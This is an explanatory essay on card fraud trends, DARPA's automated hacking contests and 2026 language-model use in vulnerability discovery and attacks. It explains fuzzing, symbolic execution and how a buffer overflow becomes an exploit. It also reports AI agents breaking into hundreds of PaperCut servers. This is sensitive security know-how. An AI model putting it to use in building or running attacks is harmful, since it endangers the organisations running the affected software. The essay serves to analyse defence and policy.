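The main fraud figures measure different things. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report, covers losses to card issuers, shops and payment processors on every type of card, and divides them by all purchases and cash withdrawals. UK Finance covers only cards issued in Britain, and only unauthorized fraud, in which somebody other than the account holder makes the payment. It counts gross losses, which include money that banks later recover. The EBA and ECB use the value of fraudulent payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus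 three neighbors, and count cash withdrawals separately. None of these figures includes bank transfers that customers were tricked into making.

The table gives all three as cents per $100 spent, or the equivalent in pounds or euros.

| Year | Worldwide | Britain | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.5 | – | – |
| 2016 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| 2019 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
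| 2025 | – | 5.7 | – |

The earlier worldwide figures also come from Nilson, as given in PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report*, by Payments Dive, and in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Dip to $28.58 Billion*. The European figures up to 2021 come from the ECB's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021*, which included cash machines, so the rise between 2021 and 2024 may partly reflect the change of method. UK Finance's early figures also look doubtful, because they show the rate falling to 7.0 in 2018, when losses peaked, and rising again in 2019, when losses fell.

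Each series in the table is fairly consistent over the past few years, and all of them show losses well below 10 cents per $100, but the table does not establish that European banks are twice as good at stopping fraud as banks elsewhere. The worldwide rate rose by more than half between 2010 and 2016, although most large issuers already had neural networks, and it has since fallen by only about a quarter of that rise. In dollars, losses grew from $7.6 billion in 2010 to $33.4 billion in 2024, mostly because people used cards much more.

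The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* forecasts that the rate will be lower again in 2025. Fraud losses at the payments company Adyen fell by 20% in 2025, according to American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*.

### Chip cards and displacement

A magnetic stripe provides the same data at every swipe, so a criminal who attaches a hidden reader to a cash machine can copy the data onto a blank card and use it. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card, and uses it to calculate a new code for each payment. A criminal who copies one code can't use it for another payment.

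British banks introduced chip cards in the mid-2000s, and counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen almost continuously since 2008. It cost £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals now use most of the counterfeit cards abroad, in countries that still accept the magnetic stripe.

The United States moved to chip cards about ten years later. Under card network rules that took effect in October 2015, a shop without a chip reader, rather than the bank, usually paid for counterfeit fraud. Visa said that by early 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had switched to chip readers. The overall American loss rate fell much less. It was 11.8 cents per $100 in 2015, according to PYMNTS's *Credit, Debit Card Fraud Losses Reached $21.84 Billion Last Year*, and the Nilson Report's totals imply about 10.2 cents in 2024.

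The main reason is displacement, in which criminals respond to a defense by moving to a target it doesn't cover. A chip can't protect a purchase made by typing the card number into a website. Remote purchases accounted for 73% of European card fraud in 2016 and 84% in 2021. In 2024 the European fraud rate was 9.1 cents per €100 for remote card payments and 0.7 cents for in-person payments. Some of this shift would have happened without chips, because honest customers were moving online too.

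Europe responded by requiring strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means the customer has to provide two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. In Cyprus, card fraud in the first half of 2025 was 1.1 cents per €100 with strong authentication and 3.7 cents without, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Authentication may not explain the whole difference, since many of the payments without it went to shops outside the EEA, where fraud may be higher for other reasons.

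Card fraud moved to foreign shops as well as online. The fraud rate on European cards is about 17 times higher when the shop is outside the EEA than when it is in the cardholder's own country. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* shows the same pattern in Australia, where online purchases from foreign shops make up 3% of card spending and 52% of card fraud.

Fraudsters next began persuading customers to send the money themselves, which UK Finance calls authorized push payment fraud. Identity checks don't help because the real customer is using the right phone and password. British losses from this fraud rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while unauthorized losses, including card fraud, fell from £784 million to £703 million.

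Fraud then shifted again, this time between types of authorized fraud. In one type, the victim means to pay a real person, such as a lawyer handling a house purchase, and the criminal substitutes a different account number. British banks now check whether the name matches the account, and this type's share of authorized losses fell from more than half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In the other type, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but the investment, romance or holiday rental is fake. The name check doesn't catch this because the name matches, and many victims trust the criminal more than the bank's warning. Losses from this type rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

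Defenders kept some of their gains despite displacement. Total British losses from authorized and unauthorized fraud rose by 6% between 2020 and 2025, much less than prices did. But the number of cases rose by about a third, so more people had to deal with fraud even though losses fell in real terms.

### AI-generated voices, documents and messages

Criminals can now use AI to write convincing messages in any language, imitate a relative's voice, and produce fake identity documents. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

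BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, reports in a UK Finance publication that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025 and phishing attempts rose 140%. It also says criminals use AI-generated faces to pass identity checks when opening accounts. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says criminals are using AI to scale up scams, and counts nearly $1 billion in attempted scam-related fraud in the second half of 2025. Both companies have a commercial interest in the threat, and their figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

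The British evidence is more mixed. If cloned voices were already defeating banks on a large scale, losses from telephone banking and from callers posing as the police or the customer's bank would probably have risen. Telephone banking losses fell by 53% in 2025 to the lowest level on record, although fewer people now bank by phone. UK Finance says that software that recognizes customers' voices still works well. Losses to fake police and bank staff fell by 18%, and losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive, the scam most like the Arup case, fell by 53%.

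Losses from criminals opening card accounts in other people's names fell by 17%, although fake documents should make this easier. This is weaker evidence, because a bank may record a loan to an invented person as an ordinary bad debt. AI may be doing more harm in investment scams, where losses rose by 40% and many victims first see a fraudulent advertisement or post on social media. UK Finance's figures don't show how many of these scams used AI.

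Banks have also adopted newer models. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of payments. Stripe said the model had raised its detection rate for card testing attacks on large customers from 59% to 97%. In card testing, criminals try many stolen numbers with tiny purchases. Visa reports that losses from a related attack, guessing card numbers, fell by 16% in a year. PYMNTS's *42% of Issuers Say AI Has Cut Fraud Losses* (2026) reports that 42% of card issuers estimated their savings from AI at $5 million or more.

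British banks say they stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61% in 2016. The value they stopped grew by 12% in 2025 while card losses stayed almost flat, so they roughly kept pace with more attacks. To detect scams, some banks now look at how customers behave while making a payment, since someone following a criminal's instructions may act differently from usual. Banks also receive real-time signals from mobile phone networks.

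AI shopping agents may make fraud detection harder for a while. A model trained on how people shop may flag purchases that an agent makes for a customer, and a criminal's agent could look much like the customer's.

### What makes a managed loss rate possible

Banks control card fraud better than they control investment scams, although they use much the same technology against both. The differences between the two kinds of fraud help explain why a managed loss rate works for cards.

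There were 3.8 million cases of British card fraud in 2025, with an average loss of £158, which a bank can easily absorb. The average investment scam cost almost £15,000, and some victims lose their savings. There were only about 15,000 of these scams, so each bank has far fewer examples from which to train a model.

Banks also learn about card fraud quickly. A customer who sees a strange payment may report it the same day, and the bank can then label it as fraudulent and retrain its model. Victims of investment scams may take years to realize they were defrauded, so by the time the bank labels the payments, criminals may have stopped using those methods. The criminals often ask for small amounts first, so the later, larger payments go to an account the customer has paid before and look less unusual.

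Card fraud is easier to reverse than bank transfer fraud. The card issuer can refund the customer, cancel the card and sometimes recover the money from the shop's bank. The issuer also approves or declines each payment, and the card networks can impose new rules on every bank and shop that uses them, as they did with chips. A British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, and criminals can quickly move the money through other accounts. Banks have even less control over how scams begin. UK Finance traces 66% of authorized fraud cases, and 32% of the losses, to online sources such as social media.

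Liability rules determine who has a reason to invest in prevention. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued that American banks managed cash-machine fraud better than British banks in the 1990s, while spending less on security, because American law required banks to refund customers unless they could prove the customer was at fault. British banks could more easily blame the customer, so they had less reason to fix their systems. Payments Dive reported that card issuers bore 65% of worldwide card fraud losses in 2020. In Europe, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 but about 85% of losses on fraudulent bank transfers.

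Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorized fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules. UK Finance says refunds don't stop the fraud, and wants technology and telephone companies to pay part of the cost. The banks would benefit, but the argument is similar to the one for making shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit card fraud. A social media company can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, whereas the bank gets involved only when the victim is ready to pay.

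## Automated hacking contests, 2014 to 2025

Software defenders can also find and repair the flaws that attacks depend on before an attack happens, whereas banks and antivirus companies mostly try to catch attacks as they happen. Between 2014 and 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran two contests for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. In the first contest, seven systems attacked one another while defending themselves, and a system that did nothing would probably have come third. In the second, which had no attackers, seven systems built on language models found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in real software, and repaired 43 of them.

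### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it and released a fix in 2014. DARPA (2016) cited it as an example of why repair by hand was too slow. According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, 104 teams entered the contest in 2014. Seven reached the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours. The teams could only watch, because DARPA had cut their machines off from all outside contact.

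Every system received the same 82 sets of programs as machine code, without the source code. The organizers had written them for the contest and put at least one flaw in each. A system could submit attacks on its rivals' copies of a program and could also submit a repaired version of its own. To count, an attack had to crash the program in a controlled way or read four bytes from a secret area of memory.

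The programs ran on DECREE, a simple operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system to do things like receive data or reserve memory, and many analysis tools need a model of what each call does. DECREE had seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account of the system the team built at the University of California, Santa Barbara, credits this simplification more than anything else with making the contest possible. The simplification also makes the results weak evidence of how the same machines would have done against a web browser.

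### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

To prove that a flaw exists, a system has to find an input that triggers it. All seven finalists searched for such inputs with AFL, a free fuzzing program. A fuzzer starts with a few inputs, changes them at random and runs the target program on each one. AFL keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and changes it again, so its inputs gradually become more like those the program accepts. Fuzzing is fast, but random changes rarely pass a check for a specific value. If a program continues only when four bytes match a particular value, a random guess will succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries.

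Symbolic execution handles such checks easily. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, like *x* in algebra, and follows a path through the program while recording the conditions the input must meet. A solver then calculates an input that meets them all. The difficulty is the number of paths, which can exceed a billion in a program with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row.

The finalists got better results by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes Shellphish's system, in which the fuzzer explored the program and symbolic execution followed the fuzzer's inputs to look for branches they had missed. Mayhem, the eventual winner, worked in much the same way. Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built Mayhem, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that 67% of the bugs Mayhem found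 came from fuzzing and 33% from symbolic execution. These shares understate the value of symbolic execution, because it often found the way into a promising part of the code where the fuzzer then found the flaw.

An attacker who finds a crash still has to turn it into a working attack. Suppose a program sets aside 20 bytes for a name and receives 24. The last four bytes may overwrite the address of the code that the program will run next, and the program crashes. Mechanical Phish would trace this input symbolically, detect that the address had come from the input, and calculate a new input that made the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Most crashes are harder to exploit. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working attacks on only 15, partly because of its own bugs.

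### Why a patch could cost points

The organizers scored each program in each round by multiplying three numbers together and then by 100. Availability, from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still worked properly and how much the patch slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival had attacked the program successfully in that round and 1 otherwise. The third number, for attack, rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the system had successfully attacked. Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain in *House Rules* (2018) that they multiplied the numbers so that a team could not win by excelling at only one.

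Under these rules, an idle system earned 200 points for a program that nobody could attack and 100 for a program that somebody could attack. A system that did everything perfectly earned 400 points per program.

Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round, in which it scored nothing. The organizers wanted the scoring to reflect the harm of downtime, and they used the pause to let rivals download the patched program and study it. Patching a program that nobody was attacking lost 200 points. If a rival was attacking a program in every round, leaving it unpatched earned 100 points a round, while a perfect patch earned nothing in the first round and 200 in each round after that. The patch broke even after two rounds and gained 100 points in every later one. A patch that made the program more than 5% slower lost points for as long as it stayed in place.

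The best strategy was to patch a program only after a successful attack on it, but the systems had trouble recognizing attacks, much like the intrusion detectors of the same period. Shellphish expected the finalists to break about 70% of the programs, so it had Mechanical Phish patch everything it could. The finalists broke only 20 of the 82. Mechanical Phish also had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke programs or slowed them too much. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone, more than the gap between it and the winner.

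| System | Points | Programs it broke | Its own programs that rivals broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke the most programs and lost the fewest, but came third. When Shellphish recalculated the scores, it found that the system would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking it. An idle system would have scored 255,678, just ahead of the real Mechanical Phish. A separate calculation by the security researcher fuzyll, in *the only winning move* (2016), gives the idle system 258,500, also enough for third place. Both figures may be a little high, since some attacks that failed because every rival had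 already patched might have worked against an idle system, as fuzyll points out.

Mayhem won by attacking early. It broke ten programs in the first half of the contest, and it patched only ten in the whole contest, so it lost few points to downtime. Then it developed a fault and made no successful attack after round 49. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem earned about 270 fewer points from round 50 onward than an idle system would have. Its final lead of about 11,500 points over an idle system therefore came entirely from the first half, and the rules let it keep that lead even though it was almost inactive afterward.

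The teams had also prepared countermeasures against each other's analysis. One team put a fake flaw in most of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to find with common analysis tools but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Shellphish's patches included an instruction that froze a popular emulator, and during the final it also froze the organizers' display. Another team's attacks left the victim's machine running an endless loop, which could slow its other programs and lower their scores.

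The organizers of the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, which began the next day, had copied DARPA's format so that the winning machine could play against people. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last. The organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), reported that Mayhem finished last of 15 with 72,047 points, while the team above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. They added that Mayhem had been ahead of some human teams at many times during the contest. The scores probably make Mayhem look closer to the best teams than it was, because in this format every team earns points just for keeping its programs running.

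Shellphish's human players had qualified for the same event and used Mechanical Phish as part of their team. The machine used the players' interactions with each program as starting points for its own search, and in this way it discovered more than half of the vulnerabilities the team found.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA began a second contest in 2023, this time with the government's health research agency, ARPA-H. Language models could now read and write code, and the organizers wanted to know whether they could help secure the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and banks rely on. Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits.

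The systems searched 54 million lines of real code, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. They modeled most of these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the project, while in others it was in a recent change that the system could see.

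*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the systems in the contest combined language models with fuzzing. Organizers and members of several finalist teams, including the winners, wrote the study. In six of the seven systems, a model read the code and wrote short Python programs that produced inputs for the fuzzer to start from. Some systems also asked the model for help when the fuzzer could not get past a particular check. Five systems had models write inputs meant to trigger a flaw directly. When such an input failed, the system passed it to the fuzzer, since it might need only a small change to work.

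Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer alone on the planted flaws, under good laboratory conditions, to see what the models added. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that showed the recent code change, which gave the model a short piece of code to reason about. Models were also good at producing complicated inputs that a fuzzer would almost never create by chance, such as a PDF with an embedded form. They did worse when an input had to go through several exact steps, such as encryption followed by a change of encoding, because a mistake in any step ruined the result.

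The scoring favored repair, with up to 6 points for a working patch and up to 2 for proof of a flaw, meaning an input that caused a crash or other abnormal behavior. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct. A bundle, which linked the findings about one flaw in a single report, could earn up to 7 points if it was right and lose up to 7 if it was wrong, because a misleading report wastes a maintainer's time. Most submissions lost up to half their value as the deadline approached, and systems with many wrong submissions lost part of their total.

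### Results of the final

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many pages still say they found 77% of 70 flaws, but DARPA later corrected the number planted to 63. DARPA also says the systems patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is their share of all 63. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws.

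The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12. The difference may reflect later checking. Every team found at least one unplanted flaw, which is good evidence that the systems could do more than solve puzzles the organizers had designed.

The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compared this cost with the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is inexact because the $152 is per task, not per flaw, and some tasks had no planted flaw.

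Team Atlanta, a group of American and South Korean researchers, won with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori came third with 210.7. Team Atlanta earned more than three quarters of its points from patches and bundles.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Preparing Wireshark for testing used about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed or crippled the second- and third-placed systems, both of which had been competitive until then. The last-placed system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned work to all the others, and never recovered. Another system lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. They estimate that a system using only basic fuzzing and a simple patching program would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout. The scores are therefore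 a poor guide to which team had the best methods.

Accuracy mattered too. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits but fell behind it after losing 16.3 for wrong submissions.

### Patches that pass the tests but are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI programs the proof of each planted flaw and asked them for a patch. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was a small patching program taken from Team Atlanta's system. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the software still built, the crash was gone and the project's own tests succeeded. Two experts read the patches and found that 20 of those 53 were wrong, as were 26 of the other program's 57.

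Many of the wrong patches removed the symptom but not the cause. If a program looped endlessly, for example, the patch might stop the loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting the underlying error. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. Some changed the software's behavior in ways the tests did not cover, such as giving an image the wrong colors along its edges, and a few introduced new bugs.

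The best contest systems did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits's were wrong. Shellphish, which also competed in this final, had no wrong patches, probably because it submitted only the ones it was most confident in. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several different proofs, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a language model review the work. Two other teams got less than a third of their patches right, mainly because they sent bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks.

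Even a 16% error rate would be a serious problem for a maintainer who installed patches without reading them. An incomplete patch may be worse than none, because the maintainer stops looking for the flaw and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find it. These figures are for 2025 models, however. According to the study, newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were strikingly better at both finding and repairing flaws by early 2026.

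### Contests with and without opponents

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, attackers and defenders had the same technology, computers and programs, which makes it an unusually clean test of what happens when both sides adopt a tool at once. Every program had a flaw, but the finalists broke fewer than a quarter of them, mostly because working attacks were hard to build in 2016. The defenders did not do especially well once somebody had an attack. Even Mechanical Phish, which lost the fewest programs, lost 12 of the 20 that anyone broke.

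The finding that patching was rarely worthwhile is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depended on a penalty the organizers chose. If a system had lost a tenth of a round for each patch instead of a whole one, patching everything might have been the best strategy. The contest also left out the patch gap. A new patch went live two rounds after a system submitted it, usually about ten minutes later, whereas a real software company has to persuade millions of customers to install one.

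The AI Cyber Challenge measured how quickly and cheaply machines could find and repair flaws in software that people use, which was a narrower but more practical test. Nobody tried to exploit the flaws first or get around the patches. The closest thing to an opponent was a rule that each patch had to withstand the proofs that every team submitted, but the teams had made those proofs for the original program and had not adapted them to beat the patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could have the systems attack each other's patches.

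An attacker running the same seven systems would also have had proof of 54 flaws, including 11 that none of the systems could patch. But the attacker would still have had to turn each crash into a working attack, a step most of the machines had failed at in 2016. A maintainer with the same proof could write the missing patch by hand. The average of 45 minutes does not include the time needed to review, release and install each patch.

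### What became of the systems

The company ForAllSecure continued to develop Mayhem. Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish and said in January 2017 that it was the only finalist to have done so. The system's components were more useful than the complete system. Researchers and companies adopted angr, its core analysis software, but the component that rewrote programs was not reliable enough to use on large ones.

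DARPA required much more openness in the second contest. Four of the seven systems became free to download on the day it announced the winners, and it promised the rest within weeks. It also offered the teams another $1.4 million to build their technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

The systems were not easy to adopt, even though their code was free. They were designed for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source maintainers are individuals or small teams who need something that runs cheaply on one machine. OSS-CRS, a project at Georgia Tech, is meant to make the systems practical for these maintainers. Zhang and colleagues hope that such efforts will let maintainers run several systems together, and they expect stronger language models to make the next generation of systems simpler.

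Attackers can download the same code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt it to build attacks, but argue that publishing it helps defenders more because the systems also write patches. That depends on whether maintainers can run the systems, check the patches and get them installed before attackers can exploit the flaws the systems find.

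## Language models on both sides of software security, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 attackers and defenders used language models on the same real programs at the same time, whereas in the AI Cyber Challenge nobody attacked the software while the machines were repairing it. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by giving selected organizations early access to its best model for finding flaws. Defenders found flaws much faster than before, but repairs to open-source software did not keep up. By the end of August, one attacker's AI agents could break into a real victim's server less than four hours after starting work on a newly patched flaw.

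### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might not handle them safely, so defenders needed to start at once. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

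*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program." A more common term is staged release, in which a developer gives some users a model before others. It is meant to shorten the lead time by letting defenders start before the first attack, as British chemists could after the Russian warning about phosgene.

The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the problem. Developers had fixed both before the announcement. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic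 publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

### How large the head start was

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also out by then, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

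Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded before.

It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding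 it in a large program. The clearest gain was in accuracy. Mythos Preview could check that a flaw was real by writing a working exploit for it, so people spent less time on false reports.

The Glasswing partners' head start over the public lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the new model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not automatically get the capabilities the partners had.

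Such safeguards are much harder to enforce on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. However, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. One score isn't enough to show that the model matches Mythos Preview, so the gap between the start of Glasswing and the release of an equally capable open-weight model may be longer than seven months.

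Britain took about nine weeks to equip its army against chlorine, and the army could order its soldiers to carry masks. Software updates are harder to impose because nobody can order every school and hospital in the world to install them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, from Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Evidently, a large company that writes its own software and employs thousands of engineers can use the new tools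 to fix flaws as well as find them.

Open-source projects have had more trouble. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in their software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If the ledger is right, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The table compares this count with an earlier one in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and takes its other November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

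| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, the number of flaws waiting for a fix rose by 2,770, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. At that rate of repair, clearing the backlog would take more than fifty years.

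Flaws are probably being fixed faster than the ledger shows. Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September, so it may be slow to record fixes. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to repair a flaw in its own products, the fix does not appear in the ledger.

People have checked only a sixth of the 37,966 possible flaws, so the total is also a poor measure of the work waiting for maintainers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company can't find enough people to check the rest. Finding flaws used to be the slow step because it took rare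 expertise. Now that models can find them, the slow step is confirming and repairing them, which still takes a lot of human work. AI can write the repairs too, but experts found after the AI Cyber Challenge that many machine-written patches passed every test and were still wrong.

Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to check the reports, and says that the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program from the DARPA contest, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Before signing up, a project can at least decide whether it has time to handle the reports.

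### The share that attackers exploit

Attackers have exploited only a small share of the new flaws. VulnCheck found that this share had stayed near 1.4% even as the total number of flaws more than doubled, according to Clubic. Flaws that AI found do not seem more dangerous than others. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that, in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the figures, concluded that AI was so far more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first.

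Attacks can rise sharply even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, defenders have to deal with 700 exploited flaws out of 50,000, or 1,400 out of 100,000. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that both disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August.

Exploited zero-days, the most dangerous flaws, have increased even faster. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for the company, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At the 2026 monthly rates, that year's total would have passed the 2025 total by the end of August.

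The share also counts every flaw equally, whether attackers used it once against a single embassy or against hundreds of schools. And it leaves out future attacks. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers may still exploit many of the flaws published this autumn.

Some of VulnCheck's other figures are more encouraging. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady at around 200 in the first half of the year. The share of known exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. But these figures end in June, two months before Google's worst month.

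### Attacks run by AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first time Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first.

The security company GreyNoise has published a detailed account of a later campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. According to SC Media, PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August, when attackers were already exploiting them. On the afternoon of 31 August, another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI agents to attack the same flaws. The agents broke into their first real victim in just under four hours and had full control of its network about two hours later.

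The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, 204 of them in education.

The campaign was over within six days of the patch. A business that met the two-week patching target in the survey Murphy and Stone cite could still have been a victim, and most of the businesses surveyed had no such target.

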